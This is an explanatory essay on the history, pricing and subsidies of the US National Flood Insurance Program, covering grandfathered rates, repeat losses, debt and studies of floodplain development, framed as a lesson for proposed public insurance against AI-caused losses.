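# The National Flood Insurance Program's underpricing and debt as a warning for AI risk pools

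## Why the United States began insuring floods in 1968

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) is the federal program that insures US homes and businesses against floods. Since Congress created it in 1968, it has charged many customers less than it costs to insure them, and by April 2025 it owed the Treasury $22.525 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*. Between 2024 and 2026, several authors proposed public insurers or government guarantees for losses that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause, which raises the question of whether those schemes would go wrong in the same ways.

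### How insurers price a flood

A flood premium starts from the expected annual loss, which is the chance of each size of flood in a year multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all sizes. If a house has a one-in-ten chance each year of a shallow flood that does $2,000 of damage, and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a deep flood that does $15,000, its expected loss is $200 plus $150, or $350 a year. The insurer then adds its expenses, mainly the cost of selling policies and settling claims. It also needs an allowance for catastrophes, because a premium that only matches the average loss leaves nothing in reserve if a terrible year comes early. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, calls this allowance a loading charge. A premium that covers all three is a full-risk premium.

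Federal engineers could already estimate expected flood losses in the 1960s by combining two curves, one for how often a river reaches each height and one for how much damage each depth of water does to a given type of building. The Department of Housing and Urban Development published the results for about 48 flood-prone areas in *Insurance and Other Programs for Financial Assistance to Flood Victims* (1966). The table gives the median damage rate in each zone, and the last column applies that rate to a house and contents worth $20,000, before expenses.

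| Zone | How often floods come | Average yearly damage per $100 of value | Yearly cost for a $20,000 house |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Every 5 years or more often | $3.60 | $720 |
| B | Every 5 to 10 years | $2.00 | $400 |
| C | Every 10 to 25 years | $0.90 | $180 |
| D | Every 25 to 50 years | $0.44 | $88 |
| E | Every 50 to 100 years | $0.21 | $42 |
| F | Less than once in 100 years | $0.04 | $8 |

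Floods are risky to insure even when the average loss is known, because the losses are correlated. Car accidents happen more or less independently, so a large pool averages them out, and the share of cars that crash barely changes from year to year. The Economic Report of the President's *Catastrophe Risk Insurance* (2007) puts it at about 4.5 percent of passenger cars. A flooding river damages thousands of houses in the same week, and pooling those houses does not average out the damage.

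Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and the yearly loss on each has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of $5,000. If the losses are independent, the average loss per policy has a standard deviation of $50. If each pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1, that standard deviation rises to about $1,580, and selling another million policies would hardly lower it.

An insurer whose losses swing this much has to hold a great deal of capital against a bad year that may not come for decades. Its owners expect a return on that capital, and the government taxes what it earns. The Department of Housing and Urban Development warned that even a fund with sound premiums could run large losses over periods as long as 20 years. Such a fund needed either a lot of starting capital or outside help.

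Insurers can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A company with thousands of policies along the Ohio River might pay a reinsurer to cover its flood claims above $50 million in any year. A government can also provide a backstop, which is a promise to pay losses beyond what private insurers or an industry fund can bear. Congress planned one for flood insurers in the 1960s. A third option is a public pool, such as the NFIP, in which the government runs or financially backs a fund that collects premiums and pays claims.

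Insurance can also lead people to take more risk or less care because someone else pays for the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. A homeowner with full flood cover, for example, has less reason to move the furnace out of the basement. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by leaving part of each loss with the customer and by charging less to people who protect their property. People may also insure less or take less care because they expect government aid after a disaster, which is called charity hazard. A family on a riverbank might skip flood insurance because they assume Congress will pay to rebuild. *People Get Ready*, an article on disaster policy in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this expectation grows. Each big relief program becomes a precedent for the next, and members of Congress gain politically by voting for more than last time.

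### Private insurers leave and disaster aid grows

Private companies sold flood insurance in the United States from 1895 to 1927, according to *Troubled Waters* (Knowles and Kunreuther, 2014), a history of the NFIP. The Mississippi flood of 1927 crippled many of them, and after further losses in 1928 they withdrew. According to *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2016), the disaster exposed that insurers could not easily predict flood damage, that a single event could strike a whole region, and that usually only the people most at risk bought insurance.

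Economists call that last problem adverse selection, and floods are an extreme case of it. The Department of Housing and Urban Development estimated that as few as 2 percent of American homes accounted for more than half of all expected flood damage to homes. An insurer that charged everyone the same rate would therefore attract that 2 percent and lose nearly everyone else. Flood cover had largely disappeared from ordinary homeowners' policies by the mid-twentieth century, according to Falkson's *Surface Tension*, a 2026 article in the magazine of the Casualty Actuarial Society.

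Floods can be insured privately, but before 1968 companies lacked good measurements of the risk and enough money to survive an early disaster. In its own study, the department concluded that flood cover was as feasible as wind cover, which private companies were selling, but that a wholly private program was unlikely given the industry's record. Falkson writes that the private flood market has returned over the past decade, now that computers are fast enough to model floods nationally and reinsurers are willing to commit capital.

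Government aid filled the gap. Congress had helped disaster victims since at least 1803, when it gave victims of a fire in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, more time to repay debts to the government. It decided on relief case by case for well over a century, until laws passed in 1947 and 1950 made relief a regular process. The Cato Institute's *Solving Congress's Samaritan's Dilemma* puts federal relief at 6.2 percent of total damage after Hurricane Diane in 1955 and 48.3 percent after Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972. Two storms are weak evidence of a trend, and Agnes came four years after the flood insurance law, but the increase is consistent with the series of relief laws Congress passed in the 1960s.

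The federal government also spent more than $7 billion on dams and levees between 1936 and 1966, yet yearly flood losses kept rising. *A Unified National Program for Managing Flood Losses* (1966), the report of the Task Force on Federal Flood Control Policy, led by the geographer Gilbert White, explained that flood works encouraged people to build in places that were not fully protected. After upstream reservoirs partly protected Chattanooga, Tennessee, the city spread further down into the floodplain, where a fairly low flood could do serious damage.

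Insurance looked like a way out of this cycle, but early attempts failed. President Truman asked for a national system in 1951, 1952 and 1953 without success. Congress passed a Federal Flood Insurance Act in 1956, then refused to fund it. To explain the refusal, Knowles and Kunreuther point to the lack of technical studies, while the National Academies stress weak support from insurers and the difficulty of finding a sound basis for rates. *Flood Insurance*, an article in *Resources* from the months before the 1968 Act passed, gives the most specific reason: the plan would have based rates largely on the average hazard across large watersheds, and Congress expected high-risk owners to rush to buy coverage while low-risk owners stayed out.

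Two disasters revived the idea of federal flood insurance. A huge earthquake struck Alaska in 1964. In September 1965, Hurricane Betsy killed 76 people in Louisiana and did $1.5 billion of damage, according to *Catastrophe Economics* (Michel-Kerjan, 2010). Betsy's victims could not have bought flood insurance, so they turned to friends, charities and the government. When President Johnson signed the relief law after Betsy, he noted that it was the sixth in 18 months to widen federal disaster aid. The law also ordered a study of insurance as a permanent alternative.

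### The bargain of 1968

In August 1966, Johnson sent Congress two reports that differed on how fast to introduce flood insurance. White's task force wanted it "used expertly or not at all." It warned that selling insurance for less than the risk cost would draw people into dangerous places, and it asked for a limited trial, with different rates for new and existing buildings, before anyone proposed a national program. The Department of Housing and Urban Development was more willing to go ahead, and Congress did so without the trial. Years later, in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Water Resources People and Issues*, White said that a small regional start with full-risk rates for newcomers would have avoided most of the program's later problems. He was defending his own advice, though the task force had given its warning before the law passed.

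The National Flood Insurance Act became law on August 1, 1968. In findings now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, Congress declared that disaster relief was a growing burden and that private insurers could not economically offer flood coverage on reasonable terms by themselves. Congress intended the program to make insurance available to people who needed it and to reduce flood damage by steering construction away from flood-prone land.

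Congress counted on both local rules and prices to discourage new building on floodplains. Residents could buy federal flood insurance only if their state or local government adopted rules on building in flood-prone areas. Owners of existing buildings would get a discount, while anyone who built or substantially improved a property after the government had identified the flood hazard would pay the full-risk premium.

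Officials gave several reasons for the discount, including hardship. In the most dangerous zone, a family with a $20,000 house would have owed about $720 a year before expenses, and the department thought many owners could not afford such bills. It also calculated that a building site with yearly damage of $2 or more per $100 of property had no value, since its owner would have done better to give it away and build elsewhere. But once owners had built, they could recover what they had spent only by living in the house. A full-risk premium could affect decisions about whether to build there, but for existing owners it was mostly an added expense.

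Another reason was take-up, the share of people exposed to a risk who insure against it. The department found that many residents of dangerous areas underestimated their risk or expected public help to "bail them out," and concluded that few in the worst zones would buy at full price. In *National Flood Insurance Act of 1967* (1967), the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency, which handled the bill, explained that it hoped to cut relief spending by getting these owners to pay at least something in advance.

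Supporters of the discount knew that it weakened an owner's reason to flood-proof a house or leave it. White's task force accepted discounts for existing property only if the owners of uneconomic buildings could not rebuild on the floodplain once those buildings were destroyed or obsolete. The Senate committee called the discount defensible only as part of an "interim solution" while land use adjusted.

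The committee expected the discount to fade as owners replaced or substantially improved old buildings, since each of those properties would then move to a full-risk premium. Under its plan, private insurers would form a pool and put up capital, and the government would bear losses in proportion to the discount. If customers paid $60 for every $100 of full-risk premium, the government would cover 40 percent of the losses and expenses. Its share would shrink with the discount until it provided only a backstop for catastrophes.

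The plan set no deadline for ending the discount. Its end depended on how quickly owners replaced their buildings, and the committee said only that premiums might match the risk "at some time in the future." About 15 percent of NFIP policies still carried the discount in October 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The partnership with private insurers ended much sooner. A group of companies, the National Flood Insurers Association, sold the policies from 1969. Ascik (1977), in a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reported that by November 1977 the federal housing department wanted to end the arrangement, which was due to expire that December. Private companies later sold policies again, but they did not bear the risk.

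### Who runs the program today

Congress decides how much coverage a customer can buy ($250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents), how fast premiums can rise and how much the program can borrow. It must also keep renewing the program's authority to sell policies, which it did through 33 short-term extensions between the end of fiscal year 2017 and April 2025.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the NFIP and sets its rates within those limits. It also draws the official flood maps, which show each community's flood zones. Federally regulated lenders must require flood insurance on mortgages they make in zones with at least a 1 percent chance of flooding each year. Buying insurance was voluntary until Congress introduced a purchase requirement in 1973.

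Cities, counties and towns decide whether to take part. Those that join must adopt the flood map into local law, require permits for building in the mapped zone, and make builders raise the lowest floor of each new home at least to the mapped height of a 1-percent flood. FEMA can suspend a community that does not enforce these rules, but enforcement is uneven. Two reviews for FEMA, cited by the Congressional Research Service, estimated that 70 to 85 percent of communities comply and that only 58 to 70 percent of buildings fully meet the rules.

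Most customers never deal with FEMA. In early 2025, 47 private insurance companies sold 87.6 percent of the policies, often under their own brands, and a government contractor handled the rest. The companies earn fees for selling policies and settling claims, while the federal government bears all the losses. Falkson argues that this gives the companies little reason to promote flood insurance to people who don't have to buy it.

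The Senate committee's 1967 bill would have capped the program's total insured value at $2.5 billion, enough for at most 175,000 homes. In March 2025, more than 22,000 communities belonged to the National Flood Insurance Program, which was collecting about $4.6 billion a year in premiums, fees and surcharges. By December 2025 it had 4.6 million policies with a total insured value of $1.3 trillion, according to the law firm Orrick's *Congressional Research Service details potential impacts of National Flood Insurance Program lapse* (2025).

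## 1968 to 2004: how flood premiums were set below the cost of the risk

Only four communities joined the NFIP in its first year, and their residents bought 16 policies, according to *National Flood Insurance Program* (1983), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. A community needed a detailed flood map before it could join, and drawing the maps took years. In December 1969, Congress therefore added an emergency program, which sold limited coverage at a flat discounted rate for both new and existing buildings in communities still waiting for a map.

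Few people had signed up by the time Hurricane Agnes struck in 1972. The storm did about $3 billion of damage and the NFIP paid $3 million in claims, according to the National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015). Congress responded with the Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973, which required flood insurance in high-risk zones for mortgaged property and for buildings bought or built with federal aid. Anyone who owned a house outright, or borrowed from an unregulated lender, could still go without insurance.

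Officials also cut the discounted rates between 1972 and 1974. Within three years of the cuts, the number of policyholders grew from just over 300,000 to more than 1 million, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *The National Flood Insurance Program* (2017). Because the cuts and the purchase requirement came at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices. The program's first administrator told GAO that the requirement made him reluctant to raise rates, because the law had just forced people to buy.

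### The pre-map subsidy

A building qualified for the pre-map subsidy if it was built before the community's first flood map or the start of 1975, whichever came later. Vacation homes and rental properties qualified too. The discount applied only to the first layer of coverage, which was $35,000 for a single-family house, and owners paid full-risk rates on any coverage above that. Most floods do modest damage, which reduced the savings from this limit. The average claim between 1978 and 1981 was about $6,000, well within the discounted layer.

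In the early 1980s these owners paid 40 cents a year for each $100 of coverage, or $140 for the full $35,000, regardless of their flood risk. The flat rate gave the biggest discount to the owners at greatest risk. Officials had chosen it because they thought people could afford it, and they had not calculated how far it fell below the cost of the risk.

At GAO's request, the program's chief actuary made a rough estimate from a few early field measurements. New houses had to stand at or above the level of a flood with a 1 percent chance of happening each year, while older houses stood, on average, at the level of a flood with a 2.5 percent chance. Based on frequency alone, the rate for older houses needed to be 2.5 times as high. Severe floods would also be deeper in those houses and do more damage, so he thought the right rate might be three or four times as high. By these figures, owners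 of older houses were paying 25 to 40 percent of the cost of their risk.

Later estimates fell in the same range. The table combines the 1983 review with figures from GAO (1994) and GAO's 2001 testimony to Congress. Policy counts are calculated from the shares and the program's total size.

| Year | Share of policies with the subsidy | Approximate number | Share of the full-risk premium paid |
|---|---|---|---|
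| 1981 | 53% | 0.9 million | 25–40% (rough estimate) |
| 1993 | 41% | 1.1 million | 33% |
| 2000 | 30% | 1.3 million | 38% |

The Senate committee had expected the discount to fade as owners replaced old buildings. The share of discounted policies fell, but mainly because newer buildings joined the program. The number of discounted policies rose by more than a third over the same two decades. Former administrators had guessed that the need for federal money would end between 2010 and 2030.

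Discounted policies usually cost more than full-risk ones. In 2001 the average premium was $610 for a discounted policy and $310 for a full-risk one. Officials told GAO that the older buildings covered by discounted policies were three and a half to four times as likely to flood and suffered about 40 percent more damage per flood. Together these differences made their losses about five times as high. An owner paying $610 could easily feel overcharged next to a neighbor paying $310, even though $610 was well under half of what the coverage cost.

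The 1968 plan called for the Treasury to pay for the discount openly, through yearly payments to the private insurers' pool. Those payments ended when the government took over the pool's role in 1978, as the National Research Council explains, but the discount continued. Officials estimated that in fiscal year 1991 alone, discounted customers paid $780 million less than they would have at full-risk rates, assuming none of them would have cancelled.

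### Full-risk rates that fell short

Other customers were supposed to pay the full cost, but GAO found that nearly every zone lost money between 1978 and 1981, including zones made up entirely of new buildings. The program had not raised its full-risk rates between 1969 and January 1981. Its second administrator spent much of his time on lawsuits over the program's land-use rules and could not get detailed claims data from the private insurers who handled the policies. His successor had to move the daily work to a new contractor while several severe hurricanes hit.

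The rates were also based on poor data. Officials still used the federal engineers' two curves, one for flood heights and one for damage. The Army Corps of Engineers had supplied the flood probabilities in 1970, and nobody had tested them since. Officials began a check in 1977 but stopped before finishing it. They also did not adjust the damage figures for inflation, although the premiums had to pay for future repairs.

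Short river records made floods look less likely than they were. Engineers use past measurements to estimate the height that floods have a 1 percent chance of exceeding each year. Setting that height a foot too low raises the chance more than setting it a foot too high reduces it, so the true chance is above 1 percent on average. An engineering professor at the University of Texas calculated that it was 1.3 percent with 40 years of measurements and 2.7 percent with only 10. The chief actuary concluded that rates based on uncorrected data would bring in only about half the premium needed for the risk, and he set a minimum rate by judgment to compensate.

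The largest surprise came from zones mapped as moderate or low risk. In 1973 the actuary and the program's engineers estimated a rate for these zones, expecting few claims. Detailed claims data arrived in 1979 and showed that claims were more frequent there than in the main high-risk zones. The maps covered the chief source of flooding, such as a river, but missed others, such as storm drains too small for a heavy rain. Residents who knew that their street flooded could buy coverage at the low rate. From 1978 to 1981 these zones lost over $189 million, more than 28 percent of the program's total deficit.

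Customers could also save money by insuring only part of a building's value. Suppose a $100,000 house has an expected loss of $300 a year, so the rate is 30 cents per $100. An owner who buys $50,000 of coverage pays $150. But few floods do more than $50,000 of damage, so the expected claims stay close to $300. FEMA raised its rates for small residential buildings by 25 percent to make up for the shortfall. The actuary had chosen that figure by judgment and agreed that it might be too low.

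### Old maps and average rates

Many of these weaknesses lasted. In *FEMA's Rate-Setting Process Warrants Attention* (2008), GAO found that some of the flood probabilities dated from the 1980s and that FEMA had not updated most of the maps it used for pricing. The rates also took little account of coastal erosion, climate change or planned construction. For example, a new shopping center upstream can send more rainwater into a river, but premiums downstream would not reflect this until the map was redrawn. Remapping is slow, partly because communities and residents can appeal. Even now, a new map often takes six and a half years or longer, according to the Congressional Research Service.

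FEMA also charged the same rate nationwide for all buildings of a similar type, zone and height. Kousky (2017), in *A Discussion of the National Flood Insurance Program*, warns that the boundary of the high-risk zone can lead people to think everywhere inside it is equally dangerous and everywhere outside it is safe.

Average rates cover expected losses if everyone buys. If one house has an expected loss of $200 a year and another $1,000, charging each owner $600 covers both. But the owner of the safer house has a reason to leave. If that owner leaves, the program collects $600 for an expected loss of $1,000. The purchase requirement kept some owners of safer houses in the program, but only inside the high-risk zones.

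FEMA had a reasonable case for averaging. Private insurers also group similar customers, because studying every house costs money. In its reply to the 2008 report, FEMA objected that the auditors had overstated how much such factors distorted the rates. GAO had made the opposite criticism in 1983, when it found the rates too complicated. An underwriter told the auditors then that the system was eight to ten times more complex than any other he had seen. Agents had to choose among several thousand possible rates and sometimes picked the wrong one. FEMA did not price each property separately until 2021.

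### Grandfathered rates

A grandfathered rate is based on a property's old flood zone, even after a new map shows a higher risk. Suppose a couple build a house in 1985 on land that the flood map places outside the high-risk zone, and they pay $500 a year for insurance. In 1999 a new map puts the house inside the zone, with its ground floor below the level that floodwater has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. A full-risk premium would now be $2,000. Because the house complied with the map in force when they built it, the couple can keep paying $500, the standard rate for the lower-risk zone.

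The house is just as likely to flood, so someone else has to pay the other $1,500. FEMA tries to recover it from other customers in high-risk zones. If there are 30 of them for each grandfathered house, each must pay $50 more. If FEMA charges them only $30 more each, it collects $900, and the program is $600 short.

FEMA could not tell whether it was adding enough to premiums to offset grandfathered rates. GAO found in 2008 that the agency did not track how many properties had these rates, where they were or how much they cost in claims. FEMA did calculate how much to add for another discount, which rewards communities that do more than the minimum to prevent flood damage. According to the National Research Council, that discount averaged 11.8 percent in 2014, so FEMA had to raise premiums by 13.4 percent before applying it.

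The same rule applies when a new map changes the expected height of the water but not the zone. A house that was four feet above the 1-percent flood on the old map and is one foot above it on the new map still pays the four-foot rate.

In 1974 officials realized that their coastal maps ignored the height of storm waves, which meant that premiums there were too low. Correcting the rates raised a typical premium, for a $50,000 building with $10,000 of contents, from about $200 to about $1,700. FEMA charged the new rate only for buildings constructed after October 1, 1981, and let older buildings keep the old one. About 7,500 policies still had a discount of this kind more than 30 years later.

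The grandfathering discount can spread as measured flood risk rises, because every new map that shows a higher risk creates more grandfathered houses. The pre-map subsidy was never meant to grow this way, since no new building can predate its community's first map.

### Houses that flood again and again

Full-risk premiums depended mainly on a building's flood zone, its elevation and the amount of coverage, and discounted premiums did not reflect elevation. A house could flood repeatedly without its owner paying much more. Flood damage of $20,000 every five years averages $4,000 a year, but the average discounted premium in 2001 was $610.

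By then, about 45,000 insured buildings had flooded more than once, with a claim of at least $1,000 each time. They had cost the program about $3.8 billion, according to GAO, and repeat losses made up 38 percent of all the claims the program had ever paid. The National Wildlife Federation estimated in a 1998 study that such properties made up 2 percent of those insured. For nearly one in ten of the repeatedly flooded homes, total claim payments had exceeded the home's value.

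The program continued to insure properties that flooded repeatedly. In 2000 FEMA listed the 10,000 worst cases and planned to buy out, move or protect 1,938 of them over four years. In 2001 it proposed to end coverage for the worst of these properties and remove the discount from vacation homes and rental properties that kept flooding. It expected these changes to save about $12 million in the first year, while repeat losses were costing about $200 million a year.

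### The average historical loss year

In 1981 the program's administrator set out to make it pay for itself by 1988. Rates rose by 19 percent, then by 45 percent, and by a total of 120 percent over seven years, according to the American Academy of Actuaries. The number of policies fell by 10 percent between 1980 and 1982. Officials then relied more on trimming coverage, and in 1983 they brought private companies back to sell the policies. By 1988 the number of policies had recovered, and the program met its target for the first time.

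The target was the average historical loss year, roughly the average of the program's yearly losses since 1978. GAO describes how FEMA turned it into prices:

1. FEMA averaged past losses, after adjusting them for inflation and for changes in the number and type of policies.
2. It added the program's running costs.
3. It subtracted the premiums it expected from full-risk customers.
4. It divided what was left among the customers with discounted rates.

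This gave officials a firmer basis for the discounted rates than their guesses about what people could afford. The target was about $390 million for 1993 and $450 million for 1994. But the years since 1978 had not included a catastrophe, and officials expected annual losses to average about twice the target over the long run.

Full-risk customers in the high-risk zones paid toward rare catastrophes, with premiums equal to 124 percent of their own losses in an average historical year. Discounted customers paid 92 percent of theirs. Because FEMA aimed only to match total premiums to total losses in such a year, the extra money from full-risk customers helped pay discounted customers' ordinary claims instead of building up in a reserve.

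A simple example shows why a short record misleads. Suppose a flood program has ordinary losses of $100 million a year, and each year there is also a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs $10 billion. The expected cost is:

$100 million + (0.02 × $10 billion) = $300 million a year

The chance of getting through 20 years without a catastrophe is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent. In that case, the 20-year record contains only ordinary years, and the average cost in it is $100 million. An insurer that bases its premiums on that average will charge a third of the right price and appear to break even every year. It would need almost 150 years of records for the chance of having no catastrophe in them to fall below 5 percent.

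If the record does contain one catastrophe, its average jumps to $600 million, twice the true cost. These errors cancel out over many such records, but only if the insurer counts the bad years in full. GAO reported that FEMA changed its method after the 2005 hurricanes, including Katrina, because giving that year full weight would have sharply raised discounted rates. One extreme year can distort a short record, so giving it less weight is defensible. But if an insurer counts quiet years in full and catastrophes only in part, its average will be too low no matter how many years it records. It could avoid this by estimating the cost of catastrophes separately and charging for them every year.

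Officials knew that the program's record did not include a catastrophe, but they seem to have thought one very unlikely. In 1994 they estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance of a year with $3 billion to $4 billion in claims. By 2001 they gave the same odds for a year with $5.5 billion to $6 billion. Claims from 2005 exceeded everything the program had paid before. One bad year cannot prove that the estimates were wrong, but it makes them hard to believe.

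Charging the right price would not have solved the problem by itself. In the example, an insurer that charged $300 million would save $4 billion over 20 quiet years, before interest, less than half the cost of one catastrophe. FEMA's officials told GAO that the program would need starting capital even if everyone paid full-risk rates, much as the housing department had warned in 1966. In the early 1980s the chief actuary treated the program's right to borrow $1 billion from the Treasury as a substitute for a reserve, although borrowing adds interest to the cost of a disaster.

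Congress made it even harder for the program to save money. Starting in fiscal year 1986, it required the program to pay its own administrative costs, but it did not let FEMA charge customers a fee to cover them until 1991. Officials said this had reduced the fund by about $355 million.

### The case for the discounts

The pre-map subsidy was deliberate, meant to spare owners hardship and to get them to pay at least part of their losses. FEMA has also argued that low premiums made it easier to persuade communities to join and adopt building rules. The agency estimated in 2001 that these rules were preventing about $1 billion of flood damage a year.

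Kousky and Shabman's *Pricing Flood Insurance* (2014) examines how and why the program's prices differ from a private company's. In a summary of that paper in Resources, *A Look at How the NFIP Differs from a Private Insurance Company*, they argue that FEMA may well have followed sound actuarial principles within the limits set by law. They also conclude that the program was not collecting enough to cover its claims over the long run, and that ending the discounts would not have raised enough to pay for catastrophic years. They see the real dispute as being over how policyholders, taxpayers and flood victims should share the cost.

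The evidence that higher prices would drive customers away is mixed. An analysis from the early 1980s predicted that about 40 percent of policyholders would cancel if average premiums doubled. GAO warned that some of them would turn to disaster aid after the next flood, but could not say whether the extra aid would cost more or less than the discount. Rates then more than doubled over seven years in the 1980s, and the number of policies fell by only a tenth before recovering, which gives reason to doubt the prediction. But inflation, the purchase requirement and the new marketing all helped limit the decline, so a sudden increase might have driven away more policyholders.

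Defenders can also point out that the 1968 plan expected the Treasury, not premiums, to cover catastrophic losses. But after the private partnership ended, the program relied on loans that its customers had to repay with interest. Congress appropriated about $2.1 billion for the program up to fiscal year 1986, roughly half of it to pay off earlier loans, and then stopped.

This arrangement worked in ordinary years. The program did not need to borrow between fiscal year 1987 and the end of fiscal year 1993. Heavier flooding then produced operating losses of about $1.56 billion over six years, and in August 1999 the program owed the Treasury $541 million. Two good years followed, and by June 2001 it had repaid the debt in full. It still had no reserve that could pay for a catastrophe, and it could borrow at most $1.5 billion.

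## Did cheap flood insurance lead to more building in risky places?

Critics of the NFIP often argue that it led to more building on floodplains. *The Dangers of All-peril Insurance*, a paper from the think tank American Action Forum opposing a similar program for other disasters, calls the NFIP a policy failure "predicated on moral hazard" and warns that capped premiums encourage developers to build in disaster-prone areas. White's task force called subsidizing new floodplain building through insurance "gross public irresponsibility," according to a U.S. Senate hearing on the program's 1982 funding.

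Cheap coverage could add to flood damage by encouraging people to build more on floodplains, do less to protect existing buildings there, or rebuild on the same spot after a flood instead of moving. Most of the research is on new building, and the findings conflict.

### Why new buildings complicate the claim

The pre-map subsidy went to houses that already existed, so it could not have persuaded anyone to build them. Anyone who built after a community's first detailed flood map was supposed to pay a full-risk premium, but builders could keep that premium low by elevating the house. According to GAO's *National Flood Insurance* (1982), a federal insurance official said in 1973 that the full-risk rate for a properly elevated new house would not be much higher than a discounted rate.

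In practice, many owners of new buildings did not pay the full cost of their risk. The emergency program gave them discounts until their community had a detailed map, and even the rates meant to cover the full risk were too low. Some premiums were also based on the wrong flood zone. GAO's auditors checked 94 insured properties in five communities and found 34 in a different zone from the one on their policies. The sample was not random. Some of these owners were paying too much, but others too little.

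More than half of all flood maps were over five years old in 2017, according to Ostriker and Russo's *The Effects of Floodplain Regulation on Housing Markets* (2022). An old map could make insurance cheap for a new house, and grandfathering could keep it cheap after FEMA corrected the map. The couple in the earlier example save $1,500 a year this way. If that saving lasted forever, it would be worth $30,000 today at an interest rate of 5 percent. A developer who knew the real risk could charge more for the house because of that saving.

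Insurance can also draw people to a floodplain even when it isn't cheap. Peralta and Scott (2023) explain why in *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, using a model of how households choose where to live. Most people dislike large, unpredictable losses and will pay more than the average loss to avoid them. Insurance is therefore worth most to them in the places that flood most.

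Suppose a riverside house has an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and its owner would pay up to $1,500 a year for full insurance. A house on a hill has an expected loss of $100 a year, and its owner would pay up to $120. The table shows how much each owner gains from insurance, ignoring the insurer's expenses.

| House | Yearly gain if the premium equals the expected loss | Yearly gain if the premium is 40% of the expected loss |
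|---|---|---|
| Riverside | $500 | $1,100 |
| Hill | $20 | $80 |
| Extra gain from living by the river | $480 | $1,020 |

Even at full price, insurance makes the riverside house relatively more attractive. This isn't a concern, because the owner pays for the expected damage and is better off. The discount more than doubles the attraction of living by the river, and other people pay the difference. If a study finds more building after flood insurance becomes available, the cause could be the insurance itself or the discount.

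### Beach towns before and after joining

In 1982, after senators asked, GAO examined whether the program was stimulating development. Its auditors visited six communities on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, including Ocean City, Maryland, and Galveston, Texas. They compared growth before and after each community joined the program, and interviewed 115 officials, bankers, builders, insurance agents and residents.

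Most of the towns were growing before they joined and kept growing afterward. In the three larger ones, the number of new homes authorized each year roughly followed the national housing market. Local people pointed to other causes of growth. Maryland officials credited a new bridge for much of the building in Ocean City. In Folly Beach, South Carolina, a developer was laying the first sewer line to Charleston in order to build townhouses. Ocean City had also rebuilt after a storm in 1962, six years before the NFIP existed.

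Of the 115 people interviewed, 98 thought flood insurance had contributed to development, though none called it the main cause. Of these 98, 38 cited the financial security it gave lenders and buyers. Before the program, for example, lenders near Galveston had been reluctant to finance building in parts of the floodplain. Another 38 cited the program's construction standards, which made people feel safer about building in the floodplain. GAO concluded that flood insurance offered "a marginal added incentive" to build on the coast.

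This evidence is weak. The auditors picked towns where building was already under way, and they used their own judgment to choose many of the people they interviewed. They did not attempt a statistical test because they doubted it would be precise enough. They also did not compare these towns with similar ones that had stayed out of the program.

A simple before-and-after comparison of figures in the same report settles little, because critics and defenders of the program could each find support in it. Developed land on barrier islands grew from about 90,000 acres in 1950 to 228,680 in 1973–74 and an estimated 280,000 in 1980. After the 1973 law pushed communities to join the program, the average yearly increase rose from about 5,900 acres to about 7,900, but the yearly growth rate fell from about 4 percent to about 3 percent.

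The economists Joseph Cordes and Anthony Yezer did a statistical study of 42 beachfront communities in seven states for *In Harm's Way* (1998), an article mainly about federal spending to protect beaches. According to a summary by Dehring, Lastrapes and colleagues in *Does National Flood Insurance Program Participation Induce Housing Development?* (2014), joining the emergency program increased permits for single-family homes by around 50 percent, and moving on to the regular program had no additional effect.

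That pattern fits the idea that cheap coverage encourages building, since the emergency program sold discounted insurance for new houses. The regular program offered more coverage but charged full-risk rates for new houses and imposed stricter building rules, so its effects on building may have cancelled out. The comparison does not prove that price was the cause, because the emergency program also made federal flood insurance available in these towns for the first time.

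### Housing permits in Florida and Georgia

Dehring and colleagues studied Florida, which had 37 percent of the country's flood policies. Nearly all its communities joined the program between 1970 and 2000. The researchers used county records of housing permits and construction starts from 1975 to 2000 to test whether building increased as more of a county's communities joined.

If fast-growing towns were more eager to join, the program would appear to cause growth that was coming anyway. The economists argue that this was not a serious problem in Florida, because FEMA largely decided when each community got its map. About three-quarters of the communities joined on the day FEMA identified their map. The order in which communities joined was also unrelated to their earlier economic growth.

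In the 2014 version of the study, membership increased permits and starts by 25 to 30 percent. All of the increase came from inland counties, where building rose by 50 to 70 percent, while building on the coast did not change significantly. In the published version, Browne, Dehring and colleagues (2019) again found an increase inland, but they also found that building fell significantly in coastal counties with an average amount of land in flood zones.

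The simple claim predicts the opposite, since the economists expected more flooding on the coast. They suggest that the program's building rules made coastal houses expensive enough to outweigh the benefit of insurance. An earlier study by Dehring supports this explanation, finding that land prices in the most dangerous coastal zones fell after communities joined. David Eckles, another of the economists, concluded in Terry College of Business' *Perilous property* that local leaders may not need to worry that joining will increase development in high-risk areas.

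The inland result is more worrying, because inland rivers flood too. But the county figures do not show whether the extra houses were built on floodplains or on dry land nearby. An increase of 50 to 70 percent also seems large for a program that mattered directly only to people at risk of flooding. If much of the new building was on dry land, something other than flood insurance may have caused it.

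Tomlinson's *The National Flood Insurance Program and Housing Development* used similar methods in Georgia but did not find the same inland increase. Joining had no effect on housing across all counties taken together. Building fell slightly in inland counties that joined, and it fell more in the floodplains of coastal counties. In both states, joining did not increase building near the coast, whereas Cordes and Yezer found a large increase in beachfront towns. Most Florida communities skipped the emergency program, which offered discounts for new houses, and this may explain part of the difference.

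### Population in flood-prone counties

Peralta and Scott studied people instead of buildings. By 1978 the government had identified about 13,600 communities as the most at risk and given them rough maps, which showed only that a floodplain existed. Detailed maps followed years or decades later. Communities then had a year to join the regular program before facing penalties such as losing federal disaster aid.

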